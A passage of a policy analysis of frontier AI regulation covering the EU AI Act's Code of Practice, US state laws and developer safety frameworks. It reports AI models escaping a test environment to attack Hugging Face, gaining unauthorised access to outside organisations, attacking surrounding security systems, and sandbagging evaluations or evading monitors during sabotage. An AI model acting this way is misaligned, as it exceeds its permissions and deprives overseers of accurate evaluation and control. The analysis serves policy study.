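The Code addresses the precautionary principle in a two-sentence recital. Signatories recognise the principle's "important role", particularly where scientific data are too few or too poor for a complete assessment. The recital's one practical consequence is that companies should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify systemic risks. A company should therefore consider how its models may develop, even if it has no evidence that its present ones are dangerous.

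The recital gives the principle a modest role. It concerns identifying risks and does not specify how much evidence makes a risk acceptable, or what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. It also creates no duty itself, though it can guide the interpretation of the measures that do. An official who wanted a wider safety margin could cite the recital, but the measure on margins would be a stronger basis because it already requires companies to allow for uncertainty.

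Other provisions in the Code are more precautionary in effect. Another recital states that companies will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Companies must also justify a release in writing, which puts the burden of producing evidence on them. The duty to estimate when a model will reach the next tier comes closest to an operative version of the precautionary recital.

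### An invented model from training to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to train a model called Alder with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training will start on 1 February 2027 and run for 100 days at 6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so Alder will pass the threshold on the seventeenth day. The company knows this as soon as it settles the plan on 11 January.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2027 | Last day to notify the Commission |
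| 22 February | Last day to confirm the framework, four weeks after notification |
| 1 March | Last day to give the AI Office the framework, five business days later |
| 23 June | The company opens a 20-day call for outside evaluators |
| 21 July | The evaluators begin 20 business days of testing |
| 18 August | Testing ends, and the company reassesses the risks |
| 1 September | Release, by which time the Model Report is due |
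| 22 September | Latest date for the full report if the AI Office accepts a delay |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated report due, with some exceptions |

The company could have released Alder earlier. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, and a company that already had evaluators under contract would not need the public call. The company also runs lighter, mostly automated tests at points during training chosen beforehand. If one of these tests gives a worrying result, the company has to test more widely.

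For cyber-attacks, the company's framework assigns a model to a tier by the share of realistic intrusion exercises it completes unaided. The second tier starts at 20%, the third at 50% and the fourth at 80%. Alder completes 41%, which would put it in the second tier. But the company's earlier tests turned out to be 6 points too low on average, and it expects better software tools to add another 5 points before the next full assessment. Adding these 11 points brings Alder to 52%, which is in the third tier, where the framework requires filters on the model's inputs and outputs and limits the riskiest functions to vetted users. The company adds these safeguards, tests them against determined attackers and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

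It then writes the Model Report, which must contain:

- a description of the model, its training and its expected uses
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced it
- all evaluation results needed to understand the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
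- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports by the outside evaluators, to the extent that confidentiality allows
- a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months

Reading the random samples may let an official tell why a model scored low. The model may lack the capability, but it may also have refused to cooperate, or the software may have crashed.

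The AI Office must have access to the report by the time Alder is on the market. The Office may instead accept an interim report with the justification and the most important changes in the wider risk, and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. In that case, customers could use Alder for three weeks before any official sees the full evaluation results. Even the ordinary deadline is later than under REACH, where the company must submit its file before it starts selling.

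The AI Office does get warning in other ways. It has known about Alder since January and has had the framework since the end of February, so it could raise doubts about the tiers in spring. If it doesn't, the release goes ahead.

### What the Commission can do after release

The Commission can start by requesting documents and information. If these are insufficient to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. *Article 92* on the AI Act Service Desk allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for the evaluation and to request access to the model, including its source code.

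*Article 93* of the AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission request that a company mitigate a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also, where necessary and appropriate, request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company offers commitments during a dialogue with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding.

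The Commission may also request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but, oddly, not Article 55. If a company skipped the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, the Commission could not simply use this power to order one. It would have to evaluate the model itself, restrict the model, or impose a fine.

A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission may fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, gives false or incomplete information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access to a model.

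For a large developer, a fine of 3% of turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A company that cared only about money might accept the fine if it expected to gain more by releasing a model early. Withdrawing the model would cost it far more, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger deterrent. That power works only while the company controls access to the model, not after others have downloaded it.

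### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

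Two incidents had made the safety questions urgent. Over the summer, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, convened the panel of independent scientists on 9 October. Later that month she said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of a Euronews report, adds that the Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

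On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. The Code requires an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the company learning that its model was involved, so the deadline is of little use if the company does not notice its model's involvement.

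Virkkunen also told reporters that the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test a very capable model. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but its wording does not require outsiders to carry them out. The Code imposes that requirement on companies that have signed it. A company that has not signed could argue that its own tests are an adequate alternative.

Virkkunen described the requests as the usual first step and said investigations were also possible, so the Commission was still gathering facts in early November. Some news outlets, however, called the requests an investigation.

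### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *Testbed Europe*, 2026). If an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, it is hard to see how Article 55 could apply to it.

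A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the Act does not apply during the test phase, but does apply if a model leaves the testing environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which partly supports the official's reading, although legislators probably had planned trials in mind rather than escapes. The duty to notify a model before it reaches the threshold and Article 55's reference to risks from development also suggest that the duties begin before release. The exclusion does not protect a company whose model was already on the market when the incident occurred.

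The duties can also apply to models that a company uses only internally. A model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A company that uses a frontier model in its European offices to write software could therefore owe all the duties. If it uses the model only in California, the Act may not apply, because placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

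### Can the Commission reject a company's criteria?

The company that trained Alder set the threshold for its third tier at 50%. A rival that set it at 60% could have released an identical model without the extra filters, and both companies could have followed every step in the Code. Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the company with the most to gain from a release has a reason to set them loosely.

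Defenders of the Act can reply that the Code requires a company's tiers to be "appropriate", and the Commission may conclude that they are not. The AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks of all signatories, so it can compare them and question the company with the loosest tiers. A company must also record changes to its framework, which would reveal if it moved a tier's threshold after seeing a bad result. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself and restrict it.

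The reply is right about the Commission's legal powers, but the Commission would find them hard to use. To reject a line at 60%, officials would need a reason to prefer 50%, and neither the Act nor the Code provides one. Comparing companies helps only if some of them are cautious. The Code defines best practice as what providers accept. It often requires the "state of the art" as well, but research has not established where such a line should be.

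The burden of proof also shifts at release. Before release, the company has to justify proceeding, though only to itself. After it, the Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model will probably stay on sale unchanged. Under the Act, the company is therefore the first to decide whether a model should go on the market. Virkkunen said in October that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

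The Commission would be in a stronger position if it could test models well without relying on their developers. It plans to call for proposals in 2027 for a new capacity to evaluate cybersecurity, according to dawn.fi. On 16 November 2026, the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics advisers published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which argues that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They want the EU to enforce its existing law effectively and expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of its developers. They would let lower-risk applications move faster, but want stronger testing and safeguards for high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments.

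The Commission can narrow the companies' discretion without new legislation. The Code is to be read in line with any guidance from the AI Office, so the Office could publish examples of tiers it considers too loose. Companies would then have notice before release, and officials would have a standard to cite afterwards.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted its own convention on AI in 2024. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides which uses are incompatible and may conclude that no ban is necessary. The clause suits a particular practice, such as a form of mass surveillance, better than the release of a model with thousands of uses. The convention is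 broader than the AI Act on testing. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test that let an agent break out and attack a hospital might well meet that description. The convention binds only the states that join it, and each of them would still have to write binding duties for developers.

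## Developers' safety frameworks and the state laws that bind developers to them

Developers adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before the EU's Code of Practice required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have made a version of the practice compulsory. The companies' record under their own frameworks is therefore some of the best evidence of what these laws can achieve.

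### The parts of a framework

The company tests its models against capability thresholds, which work like the tiers in the Code. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes ahead, and a named person or committee decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to suitable equipment. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as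 well.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release a model. At both companies, the people who judge the safeguards work for the developer.

Some frameworks lack important parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for stopping a release in nine, and conditions for stopping development in eight. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had none of the three.

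Anthropic has also changed how it decides that a model is safely below a threshold. Its first policy relied on tests chosen in advance and called for a sixfold buffer between the current model and the threshold. In October 2024 it dropped both and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that nobody yet knew enough about evaluations to say how large the buffer should be. The change increased the company's burden of proof but replaced a numerical safety margin with a judgement.

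### Treating a threshold as reached

Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, so a test may not settle whether a model has reached a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the stricter safeguards applied if a model reached a threshold, and also if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

Under this "cannot rule out" rule, inconclusive evidence counts against the developer. The rule is much milder than the strictest reading of the precautionary principle, because the developer may release the model once it has added safeguards. Anthropic first used the rule in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4.

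The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution because it "could not rule out the need" for them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards.

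The main safeguard under Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only on biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get round a model's restrictions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report such jailbreaks. To protect the model's weights from theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on the rate at which data can leave its systems. The weights are so large that copying them under this limit would take a long time.

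The classifiers need extra computing power, which Anthropic described as "moderate", and they sometimes block legitimate questions. Vetted customers can get exemptions. These drawbacks were probably smaller because Anthropic had begun preparing after its previous model, before it needed the safeguards.

Anthropic also narrowed the standard shortly before applying it. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that the danger came mostly from many users getting access to an unguarded model. The argument is reasonable, but a company that writes its own standard can make it easier to meet.

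### A "High" rating without definitive evidence

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It was the first OpenAI product to be rated High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed:

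- On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models, although all of them beat the human average of 40%.
- On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but remained below the median of 42% for scientists with doctorates.
- On ten hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.
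- Seven experts who tried it for a few hours each rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. But it still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI's reason for the rating was that small improvements add up. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and each new one was only slightly better. If a company had to prove at every release that the latest improvement was dangerous, its models could pass the threshold gradually without any single release being judged to cross it. The EU's Code is vulnerable to this problem because it lets companies disregard minor capability gains when they compare a model with an earlier one.

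OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and put two monitors on all of its traffic. A fast classifier flags anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI bans users who try to get help with biological weapons and may report extreme cases to the police.

The precautions also restricted legitimate users. OpenAI trained the agent never to give detailed, practical help on "dual use" topics, which include some work on vaccines and medicines, and it was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, praised the rating as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. But the rating was OpenAI's own choice, and a company under more commercial pressure could have read the same results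 as a reason to wait for better evidence.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

The "cannot rule out" rule had more serious consequences in August 2026, when OpenAI tested a model called Astra for its ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

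On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. Although the evidence was preliminary and only a few days old, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. The rule therefore affected internal deployment several weeks before release.

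OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had scored 100% on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer, and gained full privileges on a well-protected operating system.

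By then OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when they could not solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra never did. For use outside the company, OpenAI added monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

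OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The model could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the more advanced functions first.

Astra placed a greater burden on OpenAI than the earlier precautions had placed on either company, although some of that burden followed from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Even so, only 27 days passed between the first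 announcement and the release.

The rule determined when the safeguards had to apply, but OpenAI judged whether they were good enough by its ordinary standard of sufficiently minimising the risk, which has no numerical threshold. Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the jailbreak requests, though other safeguards might have caught them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that the model did this under instruction and was otherwise less likely to break restrictions. A consistently precautionary framework would have required OpenAI to show that the safeguards worked, with doubts counting against release, just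 as it had to show that the capability was absent.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy made the stronger promise that the company would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. If it could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February, removed this promise.

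Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had responded by adding safeguards, but it found that its own uncertainty did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

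The next level of safeguards was also much harder to reach. For the most capable models, the old policy might have required protection against theft by the world's best-equipped intelligence services. RAND, an American research institute, has called that level of security "currently not possible". A developer that can neither rule out a capability nor build the safeguard required for it has to stop indefinitely. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if it stopped while less careful rivals continued. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

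Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, also argue that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so leads to a pause or very expensive safeguards. This matters to anyone drafting a law, because strict consequences can make a company less honest about the evidence when it does its own testing.

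Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do. It has promised to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead over its competitors, and the promise lapses if it loses that lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, in which case it must match them. A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

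According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund worried that the company would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. But they note that the pledge had always had exceptions. A footnote in the first version allowed them in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended them to any case in which a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

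They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. This seems right, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law can require all of them to wait. A law would not make the tests less ambiguous, though. In all three cases of precaution, the companies built the safeguards within months and then released the model. Anthropic withdrew its pledge when it expected to need safeguards that it could not build alone. These few cases suggest that companies keep up voluntary precaution only while the burden is manageable.

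### California's vetoed test for release

California's legislature had already tried to make safety a legal condition of release. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the European threshold.

An early draft contained something close to the "cannot rule out" rule, because the duties applied if tests were inconclusive. A developer could escape most of them if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

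Legislators removed this provision before the final vote. The version they passed prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyber-attack on critical infrastructure. It also barred the developer from using such a model itself, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer also had to assess the model before release, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down.

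The final test was more flexible than the early one, and probably weaker when evidence was poor. To enforce it, the state's Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, so inconclusive evidence would have favoured the developer. The standard also gave developers little guidance, since a company in OpenAI's position could not have known in advance whether a court would consider it unreasonable for a model to comply with one in twelve jailbreak requests.

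Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is a fair criticism of a compute threshold used alone, but it applies less to the test for release, which legislators could have kept with a different trigger.

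### SB 53 and the duty to publish

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026, a law firm's summary). Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

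Under the text METR quotes, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which makes otherwise voluntary promises legally binding. But the developer decides what to promise. The law does not specify where a threshold should be, or whether a developer should treat one as reached when its tests are inconclusive. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

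Companies can keep their more ambitious promises from becoming legally binding. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It removed the pause pledge from that policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

SB 53 also requires companies to publish information about each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to have a safety framework. That may be enough to make companies publish the documents, but it is unlikely to make one postpone a valuable release.

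### What New York removed

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, the bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the rest of the law close to California's. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

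Under the bill as passed, a state official could have argued in court that a model should not be on the market. The amended law instead lets the official ask whether the developer has published a framework and followed it. A developer may still release a model it considers dangerous if its framework allows this.

New York added one power that California lacks. Its Department of Financial Services can make some rules under the Act and could use them to demand more detailed frameworks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that a state's financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies very closely, for practical and constitutional reasons.

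### Bare frameworks and the case for light duties

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI, also says that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that covers the required subjects without saying anything meaningful about how it reduces risk. His example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework he calls "barebones". He sees no realistic way to make xAI give as much detail as its competitors do. METR had found similar gaps in the policy that xAI had published by December 2025. The policy included numerical thresholds and conditions for stopping a release, but no conditions for halting development and no schedule for testing.

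The law may even encourage vague promises. A developer that promises a particular test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but it could hardly break the law if it had promised only to test "as appropriate." With the vaguer promise, it can meet the formal requirement without supplying the evidence the requirement was meant to produce, as with the incomplete chemical files under REACH.

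Bullock thinks it is good that SB 53 imposes few obligations, and there are reasonable arguments for this. Anthropic abandoned its fixed tests after about a year because they had become outdated, and legislators would find it harder to keep such tests up to date. In its latest policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Williams and Freund also warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. Publishing the frameworks has some value too, since outsiders can see that xAI's is thinner than its rivals' only because they are all public.

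These arguments support letting developers choose the tests, but they are less convincing as a reason to leave everything else to developers. A law could require a developer to state when it will test, what result would make it delay a release and who decides, without prescribing the answers. Most of the voluntary frameworks covered these points before SB 53 took effect.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 has transparency provisions very similar to California's. To address weak compliance, it will also require outside audits starting in 2028. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" and work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

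Financial auditors work to detailed standards developed over many decades. Auditors of frontier AI have nothing comparable yet, so the Illinois wording refers to standards that mostly still have to be written. Bullock points out that SB 315 gives no state agency explicit power to write them. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. He expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible, and he thinks only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after an accident would discourage companies from hiring a lenient one. He attributes these weaknesses to the state's limited capacity rather than to the bill's drafting. He would prefer a federal agency that licenses auditors and sets minimum requirements, although the federal bill he discusses would also override state laws on AI development.

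Audits could still improve compliance with frameworks that contain definite promises. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test on the promised date, or whether the responsible officer approved a release. But if the audit covers only whether a company followed its own framework, the company whose framework has the fewest definite promises will find it easiest to pass.

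## What evaluations can establish before a model is released

Illinois's audits, the tiers in the EU's Code of Practice and the companies' own frameworks all rely on evaluations. Anyone drafting a pre-deployment duty has to choose which measurement triggers it and how much weight to give a reassuring result. Recent tests have been much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

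### Compute, capability and risk as triggers

| Trigger | What it measures | How it errs | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Catches harmless large models, misses efficient ones | Train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Capability threshold | Performance in tests | Misses abilities that the testers fail to bring out | Test with little time or poor tools |
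| Risk threshold | Estimated probability and size of harm | Depends on figures that nobody can yet estimate well | Choose optimistic assumptions |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using compute only as an initial filter, because compute is a rough guide to capability, which is itself a rough guide to risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how misleading compute can be. It reportedly beat two leading American models on several benchmarks after training that cost about $5.6 million (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

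A capability threshold is closer to the harm, but it leaves out how many people would misuse the model and how well society could defend itself. Its wording can also be vague. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber-attacks, for example, refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number.

A more serious problem is that a capability test shows only the least a model can do. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that in every run it completed, the same model had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in.

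The two tests differed, and Zero Energy was easier than a real network in some respects. Nobody was watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. Even so, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A regulator who took the September result as proof that the model could not defeat strong defences would have had to reconsider within three months.

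The same test shows how easily a developer could get a low score. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in all twelve attempts. The median cost was $168, and the fastest run cost about $50. A tester with a budget of $40 a run would probably have recorded twelve failures. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved these results further.

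Risk thresholds are common in older industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such levels, operators in many industries must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. These industries can estimate probabilities from long records of failures, but frontier AI has almost no such record.

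### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model of how a capability could lead to harm, and uses it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it.

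Suppose a regulator will accept at most one additional major cyber-attack every ten years, or 0.1 a year. Fifty criminal groups each attempt one such attack a year, and without AI each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success. If all fifty use the model, that chance can rise by 0.2 percentage points, to 0.4%, before the additional attacks reach 0.1 a year. The capability threshold is therefore the level at which the model doubles an attacker's chance of success. Safeguards that limit who can use the model raise this threshold. If they deny the model's help to 45 of the groups, the chance for the other five can rise to 2.2% within the same limit.

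The result is only as reliable as the estimate that fifty groups will make the attempt. If 500 do, the permitted rise without safeguards shrinks from 0.2 percentage points to 0.02. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. They also warn that a strict risk limit would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

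Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in writing down a limit on acceptable risk. A company that has stated in advance how much risk it accepts will find it harder to justify whatever risk it later finds. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also makes it possible to set the same limit for cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Companies that consider whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, but not how likely that is, may set thresholds that are too strict for some risks and too loose for others. Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

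In 2024, no regulator was using capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 have since brought them into regulation, but neither sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Legislators have thus adopted the thresholds without the public decision about risk that was supposed to justify them.

### Triggers that come one step earlier

Matteo Pistillo of the evaluation company Apollo Research proposes a different trigger. He would break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills it requires. To copy itself to an outside server, for instance, a model would have to get hold of its own weights, obtain computing power and set up the software. A law could impose safeguards when a model has some of these skills but not yet all. This leaves a safety margin without the error estimate that the fisheries formula needs.

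Pistillo wants standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization to agree on one list for all companies. He argues that companies' current thresholds are worded too loosely for outsiders to check. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, but they are more likely to agree on whether it can perform a narrow, defined task. He also wants developers to write safety cases at set points in development. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers would choose safeguards partly based on the level of confidence in the argument.

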